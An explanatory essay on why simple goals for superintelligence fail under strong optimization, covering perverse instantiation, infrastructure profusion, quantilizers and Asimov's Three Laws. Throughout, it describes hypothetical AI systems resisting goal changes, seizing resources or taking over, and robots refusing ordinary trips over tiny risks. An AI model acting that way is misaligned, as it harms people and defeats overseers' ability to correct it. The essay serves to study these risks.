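# Simple objectives proposed for superintelligence and why critics say they fail

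## What is a simple objective, and why does strong optimization change what it does?

In the literature on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a simple objective is a short goal or small set of rules that somebody proposes to build into a very powerful machine so that it will act well. Examples are "make people happy" and "do not let humans come to harm". Science fiction writers, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed such objectives since the 1940s. Critics have mostly responded by treating the objective as the machine's entire purpose, supposing that the machine is extraordinarily good at achieving it, and working out what the machine would do. The outcomes they describe are often grotesque, and people still dispute how much those outcomes prove.

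These arguments concern a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2003 as a mind far better than the best human brains at nearly everything, including scientific work and social skills. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) adopts his definition. Nobody has built such a machine, so the debate relies largely on thought experiments.

### Goals, scores and stand-ins

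An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake. Its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help: someone who wants to be at a daughter's graduation buys a train ticket, and the ticket is instrumental. Theorists often write a final goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number. A maximizer looks at the actions open to it, estimates how likely each one is to lead to each state, and takes the action with the highest expected number. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that makes

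EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all states *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of state *s* after action *a*, and U(*s*) is the number that the utility function gives to *s*. Whatever the designers care about has to enter through U. If U takes no account of something, the machine will trade it away for the smallest gain elsewhere.

Shulman and colleagues use a distinction from the computer scientist Gary Drescher to explain why a machine might need a goal rather than a list of instructions. A "situation-action machine" follows rules that pair particular stimuli with particular responses. It can behave in sophisticated ways, but it copes badly with circumstances that the rule-writer did not foresee. A "choice machine" has a utility function over outcomes, so it can select a suitable action in conditions that nobody anticipated. Shulman and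 colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have to be closer to a choice machine, since its knowledge, abilities and surroundings would keep changing. But the same flexibility would also let it pursue a badly stated goal in ways that nobody foresaw.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, uses the term "direct specification" for writing down the rules or values that the machine is to follow. The specification can be a set of rules, traditionally illustrated by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, or it can be consequentialist and name an outcome to bring about, such as the greatest expected balance of pleasure over pain. Both kinds are difficult because people must decide which rules or values they want and then express them in computer code. The pleasure goal is simple to state in English but hard to program, because the code would need a test for which physical processes are pleasure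 and which are pain, and philosophers of mind have not agreed on one even in ordinary language.

The alternative, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity, is to specify a process for the machine to work out what to value. For instance, it might try to achieve what people would have wanted it to achieve if they had thought about it long and hard.

Much of the trouble with simple objectives starts with proxies. Designers who cannot measure what they want often use a measurable stand-in, such as smiles for happiness or exam results for learning.

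### A city tells a machine to cut reported crime

Suppose a city wants less crime. Nobody can count crimes directly, so the city tells a machine to minimize the number of crimes that residents report. The machine has three options, and we assume the first two reduce crime as much as they reduce reports.

| Measure | Fall in reported crime | Fall in crime |
|---|---|---|
| More street lights | 5% | 5% |
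| Better policing | 20% | 20% |
| Closing the reporting line | 100% | none |

A weak program chooses from the measures that city planners usually discuss. It recommends better policing and never considers closing the line. A strong program examines everything the city could physically do, finds the closure, and picks it every time, because no other measure can beat 100%. The number of measures a program examines matters as well as its cleverness. If the city had 1,000 possible measures and only one was closing the line, a program that examined ten at random would find it one time in a hundred, while a program that examined all of them would always find it.

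The strong program is working correctly. Both programs have the same goal and differ only in how much they search and what they have the power to carry out. Strong optimization means searching so widely, with so much power to act on the result, that the program carries out the highest-scoring option however strange it is.

The weak program is also a misleading test. A city that ran it for a year would see reports and crime both fall by 20% and would conclude that reported crime is a good target. Reported crime does track actual crime across every measure the weak program can reach, and diverges from it only at the far end of the list, where the score is highest. Forbidding the closure would not help much, because an unanswered telephone or a forty-page form would reduce reports nearly as well.

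A stronger search would serve the city better if the utility function captured what the city wanted. But scoring crime itself would not be enough, since a curfew that kept every resident locked indoors might score very well. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a goal in a way that defeats the intentions of the people who set it.

The numbers in the table are invented and were chosen so that the worst measure ranks highest. The example shows that a goal can look sound under weak search and fail under strong search, but not how often real goals behave this way.

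### Why more intelligence does not repair the goal

A machine clever enough to think of closing the line may also be clever enough to see that the city did not want that. Whether it would then act differently depends on what "clever" means.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite psychological research in which people link intelligence with good traits, such as care and social competence, and think of intelligent people as less dishonest. They suggest this is partly because people judge by feeling, and their warm feelings about intelligence lead them to expect other virtues with it. Even AI researchers do this. J. Storrs Hall, for example, suggested that machines may turn out more moral than humans, and offered as partial evidence that criminality falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that the human pattern may come from human brains and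 social systems, which a machine need not share. They say that AI researchers use "intelligence" to mean something closer to optimization power, the ability to achieve goals of any kind in a wide variety of environments.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" in much the same sense, roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Getting better at achieving a goal does not change the goal. Bostrom therefore proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. A machine could use immense intelligence to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom adds that such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

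Bostrom makes some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more serious objection comes from moral philosophy. If there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, then a superintelligence would presumably grasp them and act on them too. Bostrom replies that a system can be intelligent without being rational in a richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares normally about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought the man irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. A machine could likewise plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to be moved by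 moral truth.

The reply works, but partly because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. The thesis that remains is a claim about which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it would not make any particular goal easy to install. It therefore gives no reason to predict that a superintelligence will have a bad goal. It does remove one reason for confidence, the idea that a machine would correct a bad goal as it grew smarter.

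Bostrom also argues that an agent would tend to keep its final goal. It is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it tomorrow, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to it. In the city's case, a sufficiently capable machine would have reason to keep out the engineer who comes to rewrite "reported crime". Bostrom allows exceptions here too, such as an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will make deals with it.

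### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm put these ideas into a thought experiment. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles. It will enforce them with great precision throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. In either case, the principles can't be changed afterwards. They call the genie the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what its master orders, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

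Two properties make the genie dangerous. Its *superpower* is the ability to reshape the world so effectively that it reaches its goals by methods no human would expect. Its *literalness* is that it recognizes only precisely specified rules and values, and lacks the common sense people use to fill in the rest. The danger requires both, because a literal servant with ordinary strength does only minor damage, such as ruining a dish, and a very powerful servant with human common sense would stop in time. Bostrom's ideal genie combines great power with common sense, as a "super-butler" who serves the intention behind a command. He warns that a sufficiently powerful literalistic genie might kill its user and everyone else the first time it was used, and that shouting "stop" would not help if carrying out the earlier command had become its final goal.

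Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that philosophy can supply principles that would be safe to give a superintelligence. They argue that moral theories keep meeting counterexamples, as definitions of knowledge have. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier described cases in 1963 that fit the definition but seem not to be knowledge. Each repaired definition has since met new counterexamples, a cycle one philosopher called a merry-go-round. Among moral theories, the view that only pleasure matters implies that people ought to plug themselves into a machine that stimulates pleasure. A theory of strict duties may imply that someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should not stop to save the victim of a car crash. The philosopher John Danaher develops the argument in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), adding the case of a doctor who could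 kill one person and use the organs to save five. Danaher observes that humans recoil from that because of shared intuitions and background beliefs, and a machine may have none of them.

Strong optimization makes some of these counterexamples more serious. In a seminar, a utilitarian might dismiss the pleasure machine as far-fetched, since nobody can build one. A powerful maximizer of pleasure would seek out such far-fetched cases because they score highest. The lunch promise is less alarming, because a machine that kept its promises too rigidly would do harm whenever it came across a crash on its way, but it would have no reason to cause crashes.

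Muehlhauser and Helm call their cases "intuition pumps" and concede that they cannot show that every existing moral theory fails. They list more than a dozen theories that they leave unexamined, including rule utilitarianism and virtue theories, and invite readers to apply the same test to them. In a commentary carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher restates the genie story as an explicit argument. If something vastly more powerful than humans has goals that undermine theirs, doom probably follows. A superintelligence would probably have both that power and such goals, so building one would probably lead to doom. Danaher accepts the first premise but finds the rest open to question. Some researchers think that engineers could limit a superintelligence's power by confining it to answering questions. The argument also depends on engineers being able to build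 a machine's goals separately from its ability to act, which may not hold in practice. Finally, the genie is literal because the story's inventors made it so, and a real superintelligence may not be.

### Midas, Wiener and Minsky

The worry is much older than computers. In the Greek myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. The god grants the wish as worded, so his food turns to gold too.

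Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), applied this moral to engineering. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he considered a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons. Its builders would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well sacrifice national survival to secure "a nominal victory on points". Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son.

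Wiener also thought a wrongly stated goal was worst when a machine acted too fast for people to correct it in time. After ten to twenty hours of playing and training, checkers programs of his day could already beat their programmers, and he thought people might understand a machine's decisions only long after it had acted on them. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

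Muehlhauser and Helm quote a 1984 text in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky traced the problem partly to the person giving the order. He wrote that the more freedom we give servants to choose their methods, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. He also thought people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want and merely cannot express it clearly. Better wording would not be enough, because "our goals themselves are ambiguous". He saw the ultimate risk in goal-achieving programs that make themselves ever more powerful, since the slightest careless design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

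People have nevertheless gone on proposing short objectives, and critics have gone on answering them. The main ones are these:

- Asimov's Three Laws, which tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority
- preventing harm to people, a task that Ben Goertzel's proposed "AI Nanny", a global guardian mildly smarter than humans, would take on
- making people happy, or producing as much pleasure as possible
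- Bill Hibbard's proposal that machines learn to recognize human happiness and value it, to which critics replied with a universe full of tiny smiley faces
- minimizing suffering
- the one-line purposes that people have suggested for AI in more recent years

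## In what two ways can a stated goal go wrong?

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes two ways a machine could achieve its goal and still do terrible damage. In perverse instantiation, the outcome that satisfies the goal is itself bad. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. In infrastructure profusion, the outcome may be harmless or even welcome, but the machine does damage by using up land, energy and matter to achieve it.

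Bostrom classes both as malignant failures, meaning failures that wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Most failed projects would end harmlessly, for example by running out of money. A malignant failure can happen only once, because it leaves nobody able to try again. Only a team that got a great many things right could build a machine strong enough to cause one. Bostrom also describes a third type, "mind crime", in which a machine mistreats conscious beings that it simulates, but this has little to do with how people word a goal.

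### Would the result be acceptable if it came free?

The two patterns differ in whether the people who asked for a result would still object if it simply appeared, with no resources spent and nothing else changed. If they would, the goal names the wrong thing, and the failure is a perverse instantiation. If they would not, any disaster must come from the machine's methods, and the failure is infrastructure profusion. The city that closed its crime-reporting line has the first problem, because zero reports would be useless while the crimes went on.

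The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to find out whether it is true. More computing power improves its chances, so it turns the solar system into computers, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. A proof would hurt nobody, and all the harm comes from the resources the AI uses to look for one, so this is a pure case of infrastructure profusion. The case is older than Bostrom's book. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits Minsky with a version in which the machine consumes the Earth to build supercomputers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, says only that the idea may have originated with him.

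The paperclip maximizer is harder to classify because it can go wrong in both ways. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described it in 2003 as a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories, though in the 2014 version it turns them into paperclips. People might welcome a free box or even a warehouse of paperclips, but this goal is best satisfied when as much of the universe's matter as possible has become paperclips. Nobody would want that, even if making the paperclips did no other harm, so the goal itself is faulty. The factories would do further damage, and Bostrom says the harm could come from either the goal or the factories.

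The two patterns mix differently in a goal that programmers could actually write down. Reinforcement learning trains a program by sending it a numerical reward when it does well, so suppose a machine's final goal is to maximize its future reward. Once it controlled its own hardware, it could set the reward signal to its maximum and hold it there, which Bostrom calls wireheading. This would perversely instantiate the goal, but if it had no side effects, the machine's makers would be safe and simply have a useless machine. The danger comes from what the machine might do to keep the signal high. Holding it there may take up almost none of the machine's capacity, so it could use the rest to build backup systems, defences, and computers that search for new threats to the signal.

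In a commentary on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher calls infrastructure profusion essentially a specific form of perverse instantiation. He has a point about the definition, because nobody who asks for a proof wants the solar system used up to produce it. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Rewording the requested result might help when the goal is to make people smile, but it can't help with the Riemann hypothesis, where people already asked for the right result.

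### Why would a machine take more than it needs?

Infrastructure profusion depends on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Matter and energy are examples, because they are useful for almost any goal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares state part of this claim mathematically. They divide the universe into regions, and the machine's utility function scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. The machine is indifferent to a region if its score is the same whatever happens there. The machine can act in every region, and some actions need resources while others yield them. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that ties up resources for a while but returns more than it used, as a solar panel can produce more energy than it took to make.

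Benson-Tilsen and Soares then prove that if the machine is indifferent to a region and gathers nothing there, switching to a "cheap lunch" (a plan that uses some resources to gather others) never lowers its total score, provided the plan uses only resources that its other plans leave idle. If the extra resources make a better plan possible elsewhere, the switch raises the score. So if a machine places no value on the region where humans live, it has a reason to harvest that region. They add that the machine would trade with people only while trade brought in more than force would.

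The paper acknowledges that its proof is easy, and the result depends mostly on the assumptions. In its model, extra resources never harm the machine, and only the final state matters. The paper claims only that the intuition holds to the extent that such simple models apply to reality.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the broader thesis in a draft written for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to choose to acquire resources or promote its own survival. Much depends on how one models the choice. Resources are valuable largely because an agent can gather them now and spend them later, so a model of a single decision would miss most of the effect. Still, Gallow's conclusion counts against assuming that an agent will automatically seek resources.

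The psychologist Steven Pinker has a different objection. He thinks stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. That is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to crave power. But the Riemann machine's only goal is to find an answer, and it takes the solar system to build computers that help it do so.

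### Exactly one million paperclips

One repair is to ask for a fixed number of paperclips. Bostrom first considers the goal of making "at least one million", but the machine would keep producing more in case it had miscounted. Asking for "exactly one million" removes that problem, because making an extra paperclip would mean failure.

Suppose the machine has finished and is 99.9999% sure that there are exactly one million. Its utility function gives 1 if there are and 0 if there are not, so the expected utility of stopping is 0.999999. Suppose also that each recount, together with any correction it leads to, halves the remaining doubt. (The halving is an invented figure.)

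| Plan | Chance that there are exactly one million |
|---|---|
| Stop now | 99.9999% |
| Recount once | 99.99995% |
| Recount twice | 99.999975% |
| Recount ten times | about 99.9999999% |

Each recount improves the chance that the machine has met its goal, but that chance never reaches 100%. A sensible reasoner doesn't assign a probability of exactly zero to a factual possibility, because its evidence comes through sensors and memories that might be wrong. After enough recounts, a miscount is no longer the most likely error. Some paperclips might not meet the design specification, so the machine inspects each one repeatedly. It might have hallucinated the whole production run, so it builds more computers to look for mistakes. The goal includes no penalty for any of this and gives no value to anything else, so even a tiny gain in probability is enough to keep the machine going.

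The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the argument. If the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of error left, further checking can add at most 0.000001 to its expected utility. If seizing a power station to run bigger computers carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that people fight back and destroy the paperclips, the expected loss is about a thousand times the largest possible gain, so the machine should leave the power station alone. Expansion raises expected utility only if its chance of wrecking the result is less than about one in a million.

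Bostrom addresses this by assuming a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that any attempt to stop the machine would fail. His conclusion is much weaker without that assumption, as his earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, makes fairly clear. There he describes a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, and says it could keep acquiring resources if doing so had no relevant downside for it. He also allows that expansion may often not be worthwhile for machines that can't easily gather resources or that have rivals of similar power.

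Readers of the book argued about this in *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 session of an online reading group. One asked who would be foolish enough to give a machine a goal that ignored property rights. This reader argued that a machine that learned about property from the internet would also know that people switch off machines that ignore it, so the machine would behave for a very long time. Another replied that it might behave only until it was strong enough to win.

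A third participant imagined a machine that has been asked for ten paperclips, hasn't made them yet, and is near people who might interrupt it. If the machine thinks an interruption is more likely than a failed takeover, then takeover is the more reliable way to get ten paperclips. The participant conceded that an interruption might not be more likely. But this version of the argument doesn't depend on a tiny doubt, because a machine that hasn't started work has plenty of ways to fail.

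### Would "good enough" be safer?

Maybe the machine should accept a good result instead of trying for the best one, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Bostrom considers two ways to design a machine that does this.

One fix is to widen the target, so that any number from 999,000 to 1,001,000 will do. This makes the machine more confident at the start, but it still maximizes the probability of landing in the range, and that probability is never quite 1.

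The other way changes how the machine chooses a plan. The machine considers possible plans and stops at the first one it judges at least 95% likely to succeed. Building one ordinary factory would presumably qualify. But converting the galaxy into paperclip-checking equipment to make success as probable as possible would also qualify, because the rule doesn't limit how extreme a plan can be. If the machine happens to think of that plan first, it has no reason to look further.

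This objection is weaker than the one against maximizing. A maximizer looks for the extreme plan, whereas this satisficer merely fails to avoid it, and how often it would choose such a plan depends on the order in which it considers its options. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might not think first of the plans that seem natural to people, but he doesn't show that this is likely. Danaher writes, "I don't know what to make of all this," and finds it hard to decide how seriously to take far-fetched possibilities when a machine might make them probable.

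Some members of the reading group thought the whole picture was mistaken. One pointed out that people settle for good enough, juggle many goals and rule out most options before thinking hard about any, and argued that a sensibly designed mind would do the same. Others answered that human minds are the messy product of natural selection, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it one utility function. Neither side could establish what designers will do.

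### Prices, deadlines and fear of risk

If the problem is that the machine loses nothing by further effort, one remedy is to penalize effort. Suppose each recount subtracts 0.0000001 from the score. The first recount adds 0.0000005, the second adds half as much, and the third adds half as much as the second, so each adds more than the penalty subtracts. The fourth would add only about 0.00000006, so the machine stops after three.

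A penalty on resource use works only if it counts every resource that matters. One reader suggested capping the energy the machine may use, including all activity under its control. But someone would have to define "under its control", and the machine might persuade people to use their own energy on its behalf. Penalizing only net use, meaning what the machine has used minus what it has gained, would also fail, because the machine would face no penalty for any activity that gained at least as much as it used. Bostrom raises a deeper problem, that a superintelligence might revise its basic picture of the world, as scientists did when they gave up phlogiston. A limit on "designated resources" might then no longer refer to anything definite.

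Another reader proposed adding the missing instruction, so that the machine would make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The reader argued that anyone able to specify "ten paperclips" in code should be able to specify the rest. But even making a paperclip disturbs the world slightly, by using a few grams of metal, so the programmers would have to define how much disturbance is too much. A small error in defining "paperclip" would produce some odd paperclips, but if the limit on disturbance were slightly wrong, it could allow the plans it was meant to exclude.

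*Superintelligence 12* also lists short time horizons and aversion to risk. If only the paperclips made by Friday count, an investment that produces paperclips only next year is worthless. This requires a real cut-off. Bostrom points out that merely discounting the future doesn't end expansion, because the machine would discount the distant benefits and downsides of launching one more space probe by the same factor. But with a cut-off, the machine would be indifferent to any damage that appeared after Friday.

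Suppose a machine has one million paperclips and could gamble them on an even chance of three million or nothing. A machine that values each paperclip equally accepts, because the gamble is worth 1.5 million on average. A risk-averse machine, whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips in millions, declines, because keeping what it has is worth 1 and the gamble only about 0.87. Risk aversion should therefore discourage a weak machine from attempting a takeover. But for a machine with a decisive advantage, taking over might be the cautious choice, since more defences and backups would make its paperclips safer.

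### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed limiting the search itself with what she called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example, a maximizer told to make money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how often a competent person would choose it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top slice, and picks at random from that slice in proportion to the actions' original probabilities. Suppose one in a million of the plans that ordinary traders come up with would crash the market, and that this plan also has the highest expected profit.

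| Who chooses | Chance of choosing the crash plan |
|---|---|
| An ordinary trader | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A maximizer | certain |

The top 1% of a million plans is 10,000 plans, and the crash plan is one of them. On average, the 1% quantilizer still picks one that ranks above about 99.5% of the plans traders would choose. In general, if a quantilizer keeps a fraction *q* of the base distribution, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the expected harm rises by at most the same factor. This holds even for harms that nobody thought of, which makes the method attractive.

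The guarantee covers only one decision. If the 1% quantilizer made 10,000 independent choices, it would have about a 63% chance of choosing the crash plan at least once, compared with about 1% for the ordinary trader. The guarantee also assumes that ordinary behaviour is fairly safe, since a small chance of an enormous disaster in the base distribution could become a hundred times larger. And a quantilizer can do little that its base distribution doesn't already contain, so if no ordinary plan would cure a disease, the best 1% of ordinary plans won't either.

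*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested a version of the idea in a small simulation, in which an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. Up to four squares are goals with a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty square displays a reward of 1 but is worth 0. Q-learning, a standard method that learns which actions bring the most reward, could not overcome the faulty square, and neither could a variant that chooses more randomly. Quantilizing helped. With four goals, an agent that settles at random on one of the squares displaying more than 0.8 finds a real goal four times in five, for an average true reward of 0.72. With only one goal, the average falls to 0.45. The method does well here because the good squares score almost as highly as the faulty one, which may not be the case in real tasks.

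*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies retargetable decision rules, meaning rules for which changing the goal easily changes which outcomes they pick. If an agent can reach more outcomes by keeping its options open, most goals will steer a retargetable rule towards keeping them open. For a machine, that can mean staying switched on and gaining power. The appendix covers quantilizers as well as maximizers.

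However, it considers a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every available option equal weight. Taylor's proposal allows a base distribution drawn from ordinary behaviour, in which seizing power is already rare. Such a quantilizer could still be safe, but mainly because of that base distribution, since choosing at random among high-scoring options gives little protection when many of them involve seizing power.

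## Why do Asimov's Three Laws fail as instructions?

A machine's makers could also try to control it with prohibitions, whatever its goal and however hard it searches. The best-known attempt comes from science fiction. Isaac Asimov had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators, and in 1940 he and the editor John W. Campbell worked out three rules that his fictional engineers would build into every robot. In paraphrase, they are:

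1. First Law: a robot may not injure a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm.
2. Second Law: a robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. Third Law: a robot must protect its own existence, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

The laws are strictly ranked, so a robot must refuse even an important order if obeying would injure someone, and it must obey an order that will destroy it. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which puts humanity as a whole above any individual.

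Asimov's robots usually follow the laws and still do the wrong thing. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats the stories as a long thought experiment about whether such rules could control real machines. It quotes Asimov's admission that the laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to keep giving him plots. Many people took the laws for a serious safety plan anyway. After the film *I, Robot* came out in 2004, the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) set up a website and an event called "3 Laws Unsafe" to change their minds.

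### A robot that runs in circles

The laws first appeared in print in the story "Runaround" (1942). Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to a pool to collect a material they badly need. Their order is weak, the pool is dangerous to Speedy, and the robot has a strong drive to protect itself. Speedy approaches until the danger holds it back, then circles the pool at that distance.

Suppose, for example, that the order pulls Speedy forward with a constant strength of 5, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 500 divided by its distance from the danger in metres.

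| Distance from the pool | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | What Speedy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 5 | 2.5 | Moves closer |
| 100 m | 5 | 5 | Circles |
| 50 m | 5 | 10 | Backs away |

Repeating the order more firmly would not help much, because doubling its pull to 10 would only move Speedy's circle from 100 metres to 50. In the story, one of the men ends the deadlock by walking into danger, so that Speedy's duty to save him overrides everything else.

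As Asimov printed the laws, obedience outranks self-protection, so Speedy should go straight to the pool despite the danger. It circles instead because the laws in its brain are forces of varying strength, and a strong force from a lower law can balance a weak one from a higher law. Strict ranking would prevent the deadlock, but then a robot would have to walk into a furnace to fetch a ball if a child told it to. Clarke points out that a robot would apparently even have to dismantle itself on command. In Asimov's later novels, a robot would question such an order and want a good reason for it, which again means weighing the order against self-protection.

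The one advantage of ranking the laws is that the ranking can't contradict itself. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) contrasts Asimov's single order of priorities with the priorities of large language models, which can form a loop where the model puts one value above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

### What counts as a human, as harm or as an order?

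The laws don't define the ordinary words they use, such as "human." If a maker taught its robots to recognize humans by skin colour or accent, the First Law would protect only people with that colour or accent. Robots notice this problem in one of Asimov's novels. In another story, two robots reason that they should obey the humans who are fittest in mind and character, decide that bodily form is irrelevant, and conclude that they are the fittest humans.

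Both broad and narrow definitions of "harm" cause problems. One of Asimov's robots can read minds and counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. A narrow definition that covered only physical injury would allow a robot to ruin someone's reputation. Even with the narrow definition, a robot would need judgement about which injuries to allow. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot rightly snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor, but strictly speaking it injures her by knocking the breath out of her.

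Language models can now interpret words such as "harm", but not always in the way people would choose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot that operates a lift under the Three Laws. The city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know this insisted on going down to the lobby. The model decided to shut the doors and lock the couple in, treating infection as harm and giving less weight to imprisonment. This was one conversation, and the same model or another might have warned the couple instead if the scenario were repeated. The wording of the laws would not settle which response was correct.

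### Impossible choices and bad orders

Suppose two people are drowning and a robot can reach only one. Whichever person it saves, it lets the other come to harm. Ranking the laws doesn't help, because the First Law requires the robot to save both. Some of Asimov's robots freeze in such cases, and his later ones pick at random.

Random choice works when the options are equally bad, but often they aren't. In Clarke's example, a terrorist threatens a crowd, and the First Law forbids a robot to injure the terrorist. In several stories Asimov lets robots harm one person to save more, and one character explains that they compare the number of people because weighing talents or usefulness would take too long. That may be reasonable for terrorists, but a robot that counted only lives would also side with Danaher's doctor and kill a patient for the organs.

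The Second Law gives every human the same authority. An owner's order counts for no more than a burglar's, so a burglar could tell a security robot to stand still until it hears its name. People can also misuse the First Law. Clarke imagines someone who threatens to kill himself unless a robot does what he wants, and in one of Asimov's novels a murderer has one robot put a chemical in a glass of milk and another serve it, without either robot knowing that it is helping to poison someone.

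Some harmful orders break none of the laws. The First Law forbids harm only to humans, so a robot told to burn down a forest full of animals would have to obey if no person was at risk. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to label an answer "ethical" if it complies with all three laws. A model that applied this literally would label a guide to tormenting cats "ethical".

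Some roboticists would rather write rules for people. The law treats a robot as a product, so its owner or maker is responsible for an accident. Under these rules, nobody should deploy a robot unless the people and machines working together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The robot should also respond to people according to their roles, so it could ignore a burglar's orders. Somebody would still have to decide who has which role, but employers and hospitals already do this.

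### A one-in-ten-million risk

Strict priority also breaks down when harm is merely possible. Suppose someone orders a robot to drive them across town, and the trip has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody, while staying parked has no risk. The robot would consider the order only if the two options were equally safe under the First Law. Driving is slightly riskier, so the robot refuses every time, and it would still refuse if the chance were one in a trillion. The passenger's reasons for travelling can't outweigh even a tiny risk, because the First Law always takes priority over the Second.

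If the passenger would otherwise walk, and walking is more dangerous, the robot would drive because driving is safer, not because it was ordered to. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that if the First Law means minimizing the chance of harm, the other laws have no effect, since some action will nearly always change that chance slightly.

With a threshold that let it ignore any risk of death below one in a million, the robot would make the trip. But its decision would then depend on what it treats as a single action. If the passenger commutes every day, the risk of each trip may fall below the threshold while the combined risk of all the trips exceeds it.

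| What the robot assesses | Risk of death | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 in 10,000,000 | Drive |
| One year (730 trips) | About 1 in 13,700 | Refuse |
| Fifty years (36,500 trips) | About 1 in 270 | Refuse |

A fleet making ten million such trips a day would kill about one person a day, even though each trip, assessed separately, falls under the threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the travel is worth. People can make this kind of judgement, as they do when they set speed limits, but the Three Laws do not include one, so whoever picks the threshold has to supply it. The same person would also have to decide how a likely bruise compares with an unlikely death, a question on which Clarke finds Asimov's stories inconsistent.

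### Would more laws help?

Clarke tried adding the laws that the stories seem to take for granted. One would bar a robot from acting unless the laws govern its actions, and another would forbid robots to help build robots that are exempt. Others would make robots obey robot overseers and do the jobs people programmed them to do. He concluded that the additions would worsen the existing problems and create new ones, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots.

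That conclusion goes further than his evidence, because a writer who needs plots will invent rules that fail. Science fiction in general is a poor guide to how often machines go wrong. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall decisions that machines made in 824 works, mostly fiction, and asked people which decisions they would want. The fictional machines chose acceptably only 21.2% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a current model with no added rules. Asimov's stories can show that a failure is possible, but not that it is likely. The examples of the drowning swimmers and the car trip are better evidence because they follow from the wording of the laws alone.

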